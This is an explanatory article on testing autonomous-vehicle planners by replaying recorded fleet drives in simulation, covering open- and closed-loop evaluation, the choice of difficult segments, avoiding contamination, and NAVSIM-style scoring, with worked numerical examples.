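# Replaying candidate planners on recorded fleet driving to evaluate autonomous vehicle safety

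## What it means to replay a new planner on recorded driving

Counterfactual simulation on recorded driving is a way to test autonomous vehicle software before it controls a car on a public road. Engineers take a recording of a real drive, put a new version of the software in charge of a simulated copy of the car that made the recording, and estimate how the drive would have gone. The simulation is counterfactual because a person or an older version of the software controlled the car during the real drive.

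An autonomous vehicle's software has two main parts. Perception turns the output of cameras, radar and lidar (laser scanners that measure distance) into a list of objects with their positions and speeds. The planner uses that list, a map and a route to decide the vehicle's path and speed. Some newer systems train both parts as one neural network, in which case "planner" refers to whichever component chooses the motion. The ego vehicle is the one the planner controls. A log is the recording of one real drive, and it holds the sensor data, the ego vehicle's motion and the tracks of the road users that perception detected.

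The "expert" is whoever drove during the recording. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (2022), Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, use the word for a mix of human drivers and thoroughly evaluated planners. Last year's software therefore counts as an expert if the developer had approved it for the road. A candidate planner does not yet have that approval. Waymo's papers call it a "development planner", and the company may be evaluating several at once.

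### The development cycle

Bronstein and colleagues describe improving a planner as a loop of three steps. First, a fleet collects driving data in the area where the company operates. A candidate planner then takes control of the data-collecting vehicle in simulation for the length of a run segment, which is a short piece of a log. Finally, engineers measure the candidate's performance, review behaviour that the simulations flagged as a possible problem, and fix what needs fixing.

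For their own experiments, the researchers cut more than 14,000 hours of driving into over five million ten-second segments. Ten seconds is long enough to capture a sudden stop or a car cutting in, but too short for a mistake that develops more slowly, such as a poor choice of lane half a kilometre before a junction.

The paper is mainly about a model that predicts, from the log alone, which segments will be difficult for candidate planners. To train it, the researchers needed a large set of simulated collisions and near misses caused by the candidate rather than by another road user. They collected no new data because ordinary development had already produced the simulations. This is good evidence that Waymo was routinely replaying candidates on fleet logs by 2022.

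### One segment from recording to flag

In a hypothetical example, a fleet vehicle driven by an approved planner is travelling at 12 metres per second (43 km/h) in the right-hand lane of a city street. A delivery van is stopped in the same lane 70 metres ahead. In the left lane, another car is 36 metres behind the fleet vehicle and travelling at 15 metres per second. The planner slows down, lets the car pass and moves into the left lane behind it. The vehicle stores these ten uneventful seconds in the day's log.

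Months later an engineer runs a candidate planner on that segment. The simulator places the ego vehicle at its recorded starting point and speed and gives the candidate control. Many times a second, the candidate receives the current scene and chooses a path, and the simulator moves the ego vehicle a small step along it. The candidate slows only to 9 metres per second and, four seconds in, moves left to pass the van. The other car is now 18 metres behind. In the recording, its driver had a clear lane and held 15 metres per second. If the simulator repeats that motion, the gap closes at 6 metres per second and the two vehicles overlap three seconds later. An automatic check then flags a collision.

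The flagged crash might not have happened on the road, because a human driver would have seen the vehicle pull out and could have braked. A driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds has 9 metres left to slow by 6 metres per second, which takes a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, or ordinary braking. If the driver reacts after 2.5 seconds, only 3 metres remain and the required deceleration is 6 metres per second squared, which is close to an emergency stop. The engineer who reviews the flag may well reject the crash but still record a defect, because the candidate cut in and relied on the other driver to react in time. The team then changes the planner and reruns it on this segment and many others to check whether the fix has broken something else.

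The original recording contained no incident. The danger appeared only when a different driver took over, so searching the logs for crashes and hard braking would have missed this segment.

### Open loop, closed loop and log replay

In open-loop evaluation, the planner's output does not affect its next input. The evaluator scores each proposed path against the recording, and the ego vehicle continues along its recorded course. In an open-loop test of the invented segment, the candidate would propose a lane change at second four, but one frame later the ego vehicle would still be in the right-hand lane because the expert was there.

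NVIDIA, which makes simulation software, describes closed-loop evaluation as a cycle in which the driving policy produces an action, the simulated environment updates, and the policy receives its next observation from the updated state. Each action therefore affects what the policy observes next, so errors can build on one another as they do on the road.

In log replay, the other road users repeat their recorded motion whatever the ego vehicle does. The alternative is to fill the scene with reactive agents, which are simulated road users that respond to the ego vehicle.

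| Set-up | Ego vehicle | Other road users | Result in the invented segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop | Follows its recorded path | Repeat their recorded motion | A proposed path that differs from the expert's; no collision is possible |
| Closed loop with log replay | Follows the candidate's output | Repeat their recorded motion | A collision at second seven |
| Closed loop with reactive agents | Follows the candidate's output | Respond to the ego vehicle | A cut-in, after which the other driver brakes |

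Developers use the terms "open loop" and "closed loop" differently. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) applies "open-loop simulation" to any plain replay of recorded data in which the surrounding traffic does not react to the vehicle, and keeps "closed loop" for simulations in which it does. That usage leaves the middle row of the table without a clear name. Applied Intuition, which sells simulation tools, uses "open-loop log replay" in *Using Re-Simulation to Verify an AV Stack Against Disengagements* (2021) for playing back a drive to inspect perception and localisation (the vehicle's estimate of its own position), and "re-simulation" for closed-loop simulation. A reader comparing developers' claims has to check separately whether the planner moves the ego vehicle and whether other road users respond.

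Open-loop tests remain popular because they are easy to run in bulk and their results partly predict closed-loop driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports the scores of eight driving models on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark built on recorded driving, and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in a synthetic world. The two rankings agree fairly well, with a rank correlation of about 0.90 when calculated from its tables. The agreement is much weaker between individual models. WoTE and Hydra-NeXt are 0.3 points apart on NAVSIM (88.3 and 88.6) but 12 points apart on Bench2Drive (61.7 and 73.9). SafeDrive scores higher than both on NAVSIM, at 91.6, but only 66.8 on Bench2Drive. Eight models is a small sample, and the benchmarks also use different scenes, so these discrepancies are not all due to the difference between open-loop and closed-loop testing. Still, open-loop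 scores seem adequate for screening out weak planners but unreliable for choosing between two good ones.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes a compromise between replay and interactive simulation. The planner responds first to the recorded observations, then to synthetic observations generated from the same frames before the test. This checks the planner on more than the recorded views without the computation an interactive simulation requires.

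### Three counterfactual questions

The question "What would have happened?" has at least three different meanings in this field, and published results are easy to misread when it is unclear which meaning was intended.

One use of replay is to estimate what a new planner would have done where the expert drove. Waymo's (2020) account of its safety methods describes running a given software version against historical logs as one form of "simulated deployment". This aims to estimate how the system would perform without a human driver in a particular operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which it was designed. The method scales very well, and individual developers can run it themselves. It also depends most on the simulator, because the candidate may depart from the recording in the first second, and everything after that is an estimate. What follows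 is mainly about this use.

Developers also ask what the same software would have done if the safety driver had not intervened. The software under test drove the real car until a disengagement, when automated driving is switched off, usually because the safety driver takes over. Engineers simulate only what happens after that. Applied Intuition gives the example of a car that approaches the end of a traffic jam at high speed until its safety driver brakes. Playing back the log shows why the driver stepped in, but engineers need a closed-loop simulation to find out whether the car would have hit the queue. Waymo, which published a study of its public-road driving using this method in 2020, rates the method's credibility as very high because the software controlled a real vehicle for the vast majority of the time. The drawback is that somebody has to drive real miles with each version of the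 software.

A third kind of study puts the system in the place of a person in a reconstructed crash. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed 72 of the fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, then replaced the human drivers one at a time with Waymo's system. Of the 91 simulated roles, 52 were initiators, whose unexpected manoeuvre began the conflict, and 39 were responders, who had to react to it. As initiator, the system avoided every collision. As responder, it prevented an estimated 82% of collisions and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle struck it from behind and the outcome stayed much the same.

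The researchers worked from police reports rather than fleet recordings of these crashes, and they name that as a limitation. The choice of cases matters more for interpretation, because every case began as a fatal crash. The simulations could therefore show crashes that the system would have prevented, but not crashes that it would have caused where the human driver had none. This selection also affects what the perfect score for initiators means, since the system mostly had to avoid starting the trouble to get it. Replay on ordinary fleet logs is better at showing a candidate's new mistakes, because nearly all of those drives ended well under the expert.

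### Why developers use logs

The alternative to replay is to test each new planner on the road. *Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025), written for the autonomous-driving company Waabi, describes the traditional routine of extensive real-world driving, after which triage engineers search the data for moments when the system faltered. This is slow and expensive, and becomes more so as the software improves. According to *Building Worlds to Evaluate Wheels* (Kembhavi, 2025), a talk on the work of the British developer Wayve, the miles needed for a statistically meaningful result grow dramatically as visible errors become rarer, and most of those miles are uneventful. Waymo's 2020 account cites an estimate by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that demonstrating safety by driving alone would take hundreds of millions of miles, perhaps billions. Changing the planner also makes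 it doubtful that the miles already driven are still relevant. Replay reduces this problem because the same recorded miles can test every candidate. It also avoids the risk of injury when a candidate fails, since the failure happens in simulation.

Invented scenarios are just as safe and allow far more control. Waymo tests its software in thousands of simulated emergencies that call for immediate braking or steering, drawing on crash databases and studies of everyday human driving to create them. A fleet might drive for years before encountering some of these emergencies. But the people choosing the scenarios may choose the wrong ones, and Waymo cites the need to check that choice as one reason for simulated deployments.

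Logs contain real traffic in roughly the proportions in which the fleet met it, and engineers need those proportions to convert a count of simulated failures into a rate per mile. Most of the recorded driving is therefore uneventful. In a random sample of data that Bronstein and colleagues examined, about half the scenes had no other road user in motion, and in another quarter the other road users were not necessarily close enough to affect the vehicle. The proportions also hold only for the places and hours that the fleet drove, so an engineer can learn little about driving in Boston in February from a million miles on wide, dry streets in Phoenix. Waymo said in 2020 that neither simulation alone nor driving alone can support a confident decision to deploy.

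### Which developers say they do this

Waymo has published the most. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a cycle that starts with an automated "Critic", which flags poor driving in the fleet's fully autonomous trips. The company generates better behaviour for those events as training data, tests the improved software in its simulator, and releases it once its safety review finds no unreasonable risk. According to the post, Waymo's fully autonomous mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage, so the expert in a Waymo log is now usually an earlier version of Waymo's own software. Waymo (2026) says that it can use its World Model, a generative simulator, to revisit a recorded drive on the original route or a new one and test, for example, whether the vehicle could safely have gone ahead where it had yielded.

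Tesla gives less detail. Its undated engineering page, *AI & Robotics*, mentions open- and closed-loop evaluation tools and large suites of test cases that use anonymised clips from the fleet. Sawyer Merritt's summary of a Tesla presentation at a 2025 computer-vision conference is more direct, though second-hand. It lists replaying past failures to verify new models among the uses of the company's simulator.

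Wayve emphasizes generated worlds. Russell, Hu and colleagues, in *GAIA-2*, name "resimulation of existing scenarios" as one of the strengths of Wayve's video-generating model, and the company's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) presents such models as a means of evaluation in safe, repeatable environments. The Decoder reported in 2024 that an earlier Wayve system, PRISM-1, reconstructed recorded scenes so that engineers could test a driving model off the recorded route. These claims concern what the tools can do, so they are weaker evidence of daily practice than Waymo's description of its release cycle. Applied Intuition, which now develops its own driving system, is more definite. On its Neural Sim page, it calls closed-loop measurement the "gold standard" and says that it builds those tests from scenarios its fleet recorded.

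## Choosing which recorded drives to simulate

Most recorded driving would be easy even for a weak planner. In about half of the scenes that Bronstein and colleagues sampled, no other road user was moving. Simulating such scenes takes computing time but reveals very little about how good a candidate planner is. Running all of their training segments would take over five million simulations for every new version of the planner.

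A developer who simulates only the hard segments finds more defects for the same effort. However, the failure rate on those segments does not match the rate on the road, and defects that appear only in other segments go undetected. Hard segments are also difficult to recognise, because the expert may have driven through them smoothly, as in the delivery-van example.

### Uniform random samples

A uniform random sample gives every segment the same chance of selection. The planner's failure rate on the sample is then an unbiased estimate of its failure rate on the whole log, and nobody has to decide in advance what makes driving hard.

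The drawback is that the sample must be large. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework* (Topan, Anand and colleagues) gives the example of a system allowed at most one serious conflict at intersections per 20,000 hours of operation. To support that figure with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 60,000 hours without such a conflict. If the true rate were exactly one per 20,000 hours, the system would go 60,000 hours without a conflict only about 5% of the time (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Divided into ten-second segments, 60,000 hours is 21.6 million simulations.

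Topan and colleagues simulate only the intersections, and say that tailoring a dataset to one safety requirement can often reduce the amount of simulation needed by orders of magnitude. This does not bias the estimate as long as the filter finds all the intersections, because the discarded hours could not have contained the relevant kind of conflict. A filter for "difficult driving" might discard hours that do contain it, which could bias the estimate.

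Averages over random samples can also make a planner look better than it is. *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues, 2022) tested a planner, trained to imitate expert driving, on 82,198 random segments from San Francisco. The planner completed 98.2% of them without a collision or a departure from the road or route, compared with 98.6% for a playback of the expert's own drives. But it collided in 0.77% of segments, compared with 0.05% for the expert. It succeeded less often on segments the researchers had classed as challenging, which make up only a small part of a random sample.

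### Filters and searches

The simplest alternative is a filter that keeps segments with some feature of interest, such as a cyclist close to the vehicle. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo did this to build a public dataset of rare situations. Waymo sorted logs into 11 categories, including construction zones, cut-ins and debris on the road, using hand-written rules and AI models that interpret both images and text. The rules relied on labels that Waymo's software had already added to the logs, such as the tracks and predicted paths of other road users. The automatic stage kept 6,888 of 6,391,012 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers then accepted 30% of that, leaving roughly 0.03% of the original driving.

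About 70% of the driving that the automatic stage selected was therefore not rare enough to keep. The rare events it missed are harder to count, because finding them means searching the 99.9% of driving that it rejected. The 0.03% is better understood as the share that this process found than as the true frequency of rare events.

Rules can also rank segments. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) gives each recording an "interactivity score". The score rises with the number of road users whose paths cross the ego vehicle's, the number within 40 metres, the time spent less than three seconds from a collision, the changes in the ego vehicle's speed and steering, and the distance to its goal. The paper halves the total if reaching the goal requires no turn or lane change. Its hard test set is the 1,000 highest-scoring scenes from one of Waymo's public datasets.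 Such scoring needs no simulation, and an engineer can see why a segment scored highly. But somebody has to choose the factors and weights, and that choice can favour one planner over another.

Engineers can also search for a situation by describing it in words. A single vehicle can generate terabytes of data per hour, far more than people can look through (*SMc2f*, 2026). In *RefAV*, Davidson, Ramanan and Peri (2025) call the traditional method of hand-written database queries error-prone and very slow. To test better methods, they published 10,000 descriptions of traffic interactions drawn from 1,000 logs, and found that off-the-shelf vision-language models did poorly on the test.

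Newer systems use a language model to write the search program. In *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (2026), a coding agent builds each search from ready-made functions such as "changing lanes" and "near intersection", and revises it using feedback from training examples. A vision-language model then removes false matches. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a similar system from the carmaker Xiaomi EV. The system scored 77.21 on balanced accuracy at identifying the moments when the described situation was happening, where guessing would score 50. On a stricter measure, which also requires tracking the right road users at the right times, it scored 36.38 out of 100. With this accuracy, text search can gather examples for a person to review, but a count of its matches is a poor estimate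 of how often a situation happens.

Searching by similarity starts from an example instead of a description. A neural network converts each segment into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes, and the search returns the segments whose embeddings are closest to the example's. Topan and colleagues use this to find logs that share a driving situation even if their labels differ. Similarity search is useful for checking whether a defect is isolated. An engineer who has found one bad cut-in around a stopped van can quickly test the candidate on 500 similar scenes. But because the search needs a starting example, it mostly finds more of the situations the developer already knows about.

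### Learning difficulty from simulated failures

Bronstein and colleagues train a "difficulty model" on earlier candidates' simulated failures, so they don't have to define difficulty by hand. Scoring a segment with the model takes much less computation than simulating the segment, so a developer can score the whole archive.

For each segment, the software draws two top-down images of the scene, one showing the ego vehicle's path and the other showing the lanes, crosswalks, stop signs and other road users' paths.

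A neural network turns each image into an embedding. The researchers train it contrastively, giving it pairs of images and having it predict whether both came from the same segment. The network can only do this well by learning how a driver's motion relates to the surroundings. For example, a path that stops halfway along a street fits a scene where a pedestrian is crossing there, but fits an empty street badly. This stage needs no human labels.

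The difficulty labels come from Waymo's routine simulations of several candidate planners in different areas, after people have triaged the results to pick out the real problems. A segment counts as positive if the simulation ended in a collision or near miss attributable to the planner.

Finally, a small network learns to predict that outcome from the segment's embedding. Its input doesn't include which planner was driving, so its predictions average over the differences between planners. The researchers argue that the predictions therefore reflect the difficulty of the situation itself.

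They trained this last network on 5,600 positive and 80,000 negative examples. They had to cut the negatives by several orders of magnitude to get a workable mix, because collisions and near misses are so rare, even in simulation.

The model's scores run from 0 to 1 but are not probabilities, because positives make up 6.5% of the training examples and a far smaller share of ordinary driving. If the researchers had kept one in every thousand negatives, for example, a score of 0.5 would correspond to a real probability of about 0.1%, even if the network had fitted its training data perfectly. The researchers left the scores uncalibrated because fitting them to such a small base rate is numerically unstable. Based on their published averages, the mean score across the planning agent's training data is about 0.16. Read as a probability, that would wrongly imply a collision or near miss in one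 segment out of six.

The order of the scores is still informative, so the researchers divide the segments into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest. The hardest group starts at a score of 0.41, and only about 0.5% of segments score above 0.85.

The model is limited because it learned only from collisions and near misses and treats a scrape and a fatal crash alike. Bronstein and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple rule for removing nearly empty scenes might serve the same purpose, though they say it is hard to judge in advance how well it would work.

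### How well difficulty carries over to another planner

The difficulty model is only useful for testing a new planner if that planner also tends to fail on the segments where earlier ones failed. Bronstein and colleagues checked this with planning agents trained by imitation, which differed substantially from the planners used to produce the model's training labels. The agents' collision rates rose clearly from the easiest group of segments to the hardest. The agents also left the route and the road more often in the harder groups, although the difficulty model was not trained on those errors.

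*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) used the same kind of difficulty score to compare four planners in log replay. The table gives the percentage of segments in which each planner, trained on the full range of difficulty, collided or left the road.

| Planner | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning (copies the expert's action at each moment) | 9.74 | 6.72 | 5.14 | 4.35 |
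| MGAIL (learns to imitate whole drives in simulation) | 7.28 | 4.22 | 3.40 | 2.48 |
| SAC (learns from penalties for collisions and leaving the road) | 5.29 | 4.64 | 4.12 | 6.66 |
| BC-SAC (combines imitation with those penalties) | 3.72 | 2.88 | 2.64 | 3.35 |

The two planners that only imitate failed more often on the segments scored as hardest, as intended. MGAIL failed almost three times as often on the hardest 1% as on the full range. But SAC, which learned without any expert driving, failed more often on the full range than on the hardest segments. If all of SAC's failure rates came from the same collection of logs, its rate on the easier half would have to be about 9%, more than double its rate on the harder half.

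The hard sets came from separate logs, however, so differences in the data may explain some of this reversal. Log replay also penalises a planner that drives unlike the expert. SAC covered only 78% of the expert's distance, and in one example it slowed down in an intersection and a replayed car hit it from behind. Even so, the score was least reliable for the planner that drove least like the expert, so a developer changing to a new kind of planner has reason not to rely on it alone.

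### Finding failures that earlier planners did not have

Suppose a redesigned planner sometimes drifts over the kerb where a lane divides on an empty road. No earlier candidate did this, so the difficulty model has learned to give such roads low scores. A developer that simulates only high-scoring segments will miss the defect. The next difficulty model can then repeat the mistake, because it will learn from simulations that contain no failures on easy roads.

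In experiments by Bronstein and colleagues, agents trained on a tenth of the data, with a growing share of hard segments, had about 15% fewer collisions and 14% fewer route failures than agents trained on all of it. Agents trained only on the hardest tenth did no better than the baseline on easy segments, where they left the route and the road especially often. A test set drawn only from the hardest segments would have shown these agents' improvement but missed their failures on easy segments.

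Distelzweig and colleagues found that the choice of scenes can even reverse the ranking of two planners. They compared PDM, a rule-based planner, with one trained by reinforcement learning. When the other cars followed a standard rule-based traffic model, the learned planner led by 46.7 to 24.0 on the 1,000 hard scenes, but PDM led by 63.7 to 58.8 on 1,000 random scenes. The ranking reversed in the same way with all eight kinds of simulated traffic. PDM cannot change lanes, and the interactivity score gives extra weight to scenes that require a turn or lane change, so the hard set was probably harder for PDM than for the learned planner.

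One remedy is to estimate difficulty separately for each planner. *Continual Driving Policy Optimization with Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula* (2023) calls difficulty "individualized and non-universal". Its method simulates the current planner on a random sample of scenarios, then trains a model on the resulting collisions to predict which of the remaining scenarios will be difficult for that planner. However, the developer has to run new simulations whenever the planner changes, and a good planner may collide too rarely in a small sample for the model to learn much.

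Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, try to get more out of a limited number of simulations. Their driving experiment uses open-loop playback as a cheap guide to expensive closed-loop runs:

1. Starting from a small set of closed-loop results, the method trains a model to predict the planner's risk in other scenes.
2. It shortlists scenes that differ from those already tested.
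3. It corrects the predicted risk for each one using open-loop results from similar scenes, which count for more where they correlate strongly with the closed-loop predictions.
4. It picks a varied batch from the scenes above a risk threshold, runs them in closed loop and retrains the model on the results.

In tests on driving, a robot arm and a walking robot, this method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods with the same budget. It still concentrates on scenes where its model predicts a failure, so it can miss a defect that leaves no sign in either the open-loop scores or the first closed-loop results.

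The more general protection is to keep a uniform random sample alongside the hard set. Bronstein and colleagues tested their agents on 20,000 random segments and 10,000 with scores in the top 1%, and Distelzweig and colleagues used equal numbers of random and hard segments. The random sample doesn't depend on anyone's idea of difficulty, so a new weakness on easy roads is as likely to appear in it as any other equally common defect.

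Twenty thousand randomly chosen ten-second segments add up to about 56 hours of driving. A defect that occurs on average once every ten hours is almost certain to appear in them, but one that occurs once every thousand hours has only about a 5% chance. With a sample of this size, the team can therefore detect that a new planner has become worse at ordinary driving, but will miss most rare defects. Drawing some segments from every difficulty group is a useful compromise. If the team records each segment's chance of selection, it can later reweight the results to estimate an overall failure rate.

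All of this requires the developer to keep its logs of easy drives. Bronstein and colleagues suggest using difficulty scores to decide which sensor data to store. That would save money, but a developer that deletes most of its low-scoring drives can no longer take a proper random sample of its driving.

### Keeping test drives separate from development

When a candidate planner fails a segment, engineers change the planner and rerun the segment until it passes. The segment is then a good regression test, because a new failure there means someone has broken the fix. But it is no longer good evidence about driving in general, because the team adjusted the planner to pass it. This problem, called contamination, makes a planner look safer than it is.

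If a candidate fails 100 of 10,000 segments and the team fixes 90 of those failures, the failure rate on that set drops from 1% to 0.1%. But if the fixes were too specific to those scenes, a fresh set of 10,000 segments from the same roads might still produce 80 failures. A large gap in failure rate between the familiar set and a fresh one is the clearest sign of contamination.

A vehicle that passes the same roadworks six times in a day records six nearly identical tests, so removing only the exact test segments from the training data is not enough. Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues, therefore keep everything one vehicle recorded in a day in the same partition, so that no drive supplies both training and test segments.

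The model that chooses the tests also needs training data separate from the test segments. If it was trained on simulations of those segments, it can pick out failures that were in its training data, and the hard set will seem better chosen than it would be with new logs. Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues trained an earlier version of the difficulty model on data at least three months older than the data in their planner experiments. For the later model, Bronstein and colleagues left a gap of more than six months. They also took their test sets from a different period than the planner's training data.

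Separating logs by region tests how well a planner handles streets it has never trained on, which matters to a company about to expand. In the dataset that Xu and colleagues built, most segments come from three cities, and the remaining cities appear only in the test set. A company that wants to know how its planner will perform next month in its present city learns more from recent held-out days there.

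Held-out logs also become a little less useful as an independent test each time engineers study the failures in them and change the planner in response, even if nobody trains on them. Xu and colleagues hide the last eight seconds of each test segment from outside researchers, which makes it harder to tune a planner to the test set. Inside a company, a separate team could hold the logs and release only the overall results until the planner's design is final.

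Developers with a working fleet can also regularly replace the held-out set with new logs and move the old set into the regression tests. The new logs may come from a wetter month or busier streets, so a higher failure rate may not mean the planner has got worse. Running the previous planner on the same logs helps distinguish a worse planner from harder driving conditions.

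## Putting the candidate planner into a recorded scene

A log records only what happened while the expert was driving. To test a candidate planner in the same scene, the simulator has to supply the car's motion, its sensor readings and the behaviour of other road users as they would have been with the planner driving. Simulators differ mainly in how much of this they model and how much they copy from the log. More modelling allows tests further from the expert's path, but it takes more resources and adds errors that engineers can mistake for faults in the planner.

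### The simulation loop

Many planners need the last second or two of driving as input, as well as the recorded starting position, heading and speed. The planner also needs a destination, which can reveal part of the path the human driver took. According to *NAVSIM* (2024), most planners tested on one popular dataset received a "left", "right" or "straight" command taken from the end of the human driver's path. The NAVSIM benchmark takes the command from the map's lanes instead.

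The candidate then returns a plan, usually a list of positions for the next few seconds. A controller turns the plan into steering and acceleration, and a vehicle model calculates the resulting motion. NAVSIM uses the kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as if it had one front and one rear wheel. In its simplest form, the car's heading changes at a rate of v·tan(δ)/L, where v is the speed, δ the steering angle and L the distance between the axles. At 12 metres per second, with axles 3 metres apart and the wheels turned by 2 degrees, the car turns by about 8 degrees per second. The model assumes that the tyres never slide, which is reasonable for an ordinary lane change but makes a planner that swerves hard on a wet road look safer than it is.

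A real car also takes time to process its sensor data and apply the brakes. At 12 metres per second, it travels 3.6 metres during a 0.3-second delay, so a simulator that leaves out the delay makes the planner look safer than it is. AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from NVIDIA, lets users add artificial delays. In a public competition built on AlpaSim, planners must fit into 16 GiB of graphics memory and aim to produce a new plan every 0.1 seconds, according to KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), a post by one of the research groups running the competition.

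The loop repeats until it reaches a chosen time horizon. nuPlan, a public simulator based on recorded traffic, runs for 15 seconds by default. In the delivery-van example, a four-second run would end just as the candidate moves left, three seconds before the collision. Longer runs show more of the consequences of the candidate's actions, but they leave more time for pose divergence, the growing gap between the simulated and recorded positions.

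### What the planner receives as input

The input that takes the least computation is the list of recorded object tracks. The simulator skips perception and gives the planner each road user's position and speed, recalculated for the ego vehicle's new position. This works well for finding planning mistakes, such as pulling into a gap that is too small. It hides perception mistakes, because the planner receives the van's exact position even if the real software would have detected the van late. It also cannot test a neural network that drives directly from camera images. And if the tracks come only from the expert's sensors, a cyclist whom the van blocked from the expert's view will still be missing after the candidate has moved to a lane with a clear view.

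Replaying raw sensor data tests the complete software on real images, including glare and dirt on the lens. It can reveal when the software misses a pedestrian or detects an obstacle that isn't there. But the images are correct only along the recorded path. If the candidate moves a metre to the left, the images still show the road from where the expert was.

Replaying raw data can hide a planner's failure to react. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes the "copycat problem", in which a planner learns to continue at its present speed because human drivers usually do. On the road, such a planner brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. In an open-loop test, however, the recorded driver brakes, so the recorded speed falls from frame to frame, and a planner that copies each new speed appears to slow down too. In closed loop, the speed falls only if the planner itself brakes.

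The third option is to re-render the sensor data from the ego vehicle's new position. This lets engineers test perception and planning together after the candidate has left the expert's path, but a badly rendered car can cause a failure that would not happen with a real one.

### Why distance from the expert's path is a poor score

Open-loop tests traditionally use the average displacement error, which is the average distance between the planned and recorded positions at matching times. KE:SAI gives an example in which the expert drives at 100 km/h. A planner that stays in its lane at 70 km/h falls another 8.3 metres behind every second. Its average error over eight points half a second apart is 18.75 metres. A planner that keeps the expert's speed but swerves 1.8 metres to the right, off the road, has an error of only 0.90 metres.

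The measure fails here because a harmless difference in speed soon adds up to tens of metres, while a metre or two sideways can separate safe driving from a crash. It also counts any departure from the expert's choice as an error, although braking behind the van and passing it may both be safe.

Easy data makes the problem worse. *NAVSIM* cites earlier work on nuScenes, a public dataset in which about 75% of the scenes involve simple straight driving. A small network tested there, given only the car's own motion and no sensor data about its surroundings, matched the best displacement errors of its time.

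*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compares the displacement errors of seven planners with their scores in a closed-loop simulator. UniAD had the smallest error, 0.73 metres, but the second-lowest driving score. Hydra-NeXt had the best driving score, with an error of 0.92 metres. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between error and driving score, but recalculating it from the published table gives about −0.14. With seven planners, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. But the planner with by far the largest error, 1.70 metres, had the worst driving score, so displacement error may still help identify very poor planners.

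### NAVSIM

Like an open-loop test, NAVSIM takes little compute, but it scores the consequences of the plan instead of its distance from the expert's. The planner receives real sensor data once and commits to a path for four seconds. The simulator moves the ego vehicle along that path in steps of 0.1 seconds, while the other road users repeat their recorded motion. The planner gets no new information during the run, so the simulator doesn't need to render new images. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, therefore classifies NAVSIM as open-loop evaluation with simulation-based metrics.

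The score for each scene is:

score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

- NC is 0 if the ego vehicle causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and otherwise 1.
- DAC is 0 if it leaves the drivable area and otherwise 1.
- EP, for progress, compares the distance covered with what a rule-based planner could safely achieve.
- TTC is 0 if the ego vehicle comes too close in time to a collision, assuming that it holds its speed and heading, and otherwise 1.
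- C measures comfort, based on acceleration and how abruptly it changes.

A safe, smooth plan scores (3 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.83, if it covers 60% of the achievable distance. A plan that leaves the road scores zero, however well it does on everything else.

Because most driving is easy, NAVSIM leaves out scenes in which holding speed and heading constant scores above 80%. This cuts that strategy's average score from 79% to 22%. NAVSIM also leaves out scenes in which the human driver scores below 80%, mainly to remove labelling errors, so the human average of about 95% is partly a result of the selection.

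To check the method, the researchers ran 151 planners, many of them variants of one another, through 396 scenarios in nuPlan. For each of the five types of planner, NAVSIM's score correlated better with the closed-loop results than nuPlan's distance-based score did. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* later compared 83 planners and found a linear correlation of 0.83 between such one-stage tests and closed-loop results. Part of this agreement arises because NAVSIM's score reimplements nuPlan's closed-loop score.

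NAVSIM's agreement with Bench2Drive, the closed-loop benchmark discussed earlier, depends more on progress than on safety. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* found a rank correlation of 0.83 for the progress part of NAVSIM's score, but only 0.45 for the collision part. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight planners, yet came fifth in closed loop. The paper attributes this to SafeDrive's cautious driving, since Bench2Drive penalises slow vehicles. The high overall correlation is therefore weak evidence that NAVSIM's score predicts collisions.

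NAVSIM also treats rear-end collisions into the ego vehicle as not its fault. The cut-in from the delivery-van example might therefore not lower the candidate's score, even if the four seconds included the impact. The scale also has little room left at the top. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports a score of 94.6, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers. The planner scored lower than the humans on collisions (99.1 against 100) and made up most of the difference by covering more distance.

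### Pseudo-simulation

Pseudo-simulation, part of NAVSIM's second version, adds a test of recovery. Before any planner runs, the software reconstructs each scene and renders views from places the car might have reached after four seconds. These start points are spaced every 5 metres along the road and every 0.5 metres across it, up to 2 metres to either side of the expert's position. The software gives each one a plausible heading and recent motion taken from human driving.

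The planner first drives from the recorded view, as in NAVSIM, except that the other vehicles now react to it. It then drives for another four seconds from each of the prepared start points. The combined score is:

score = s₁ × Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²/2σ²)

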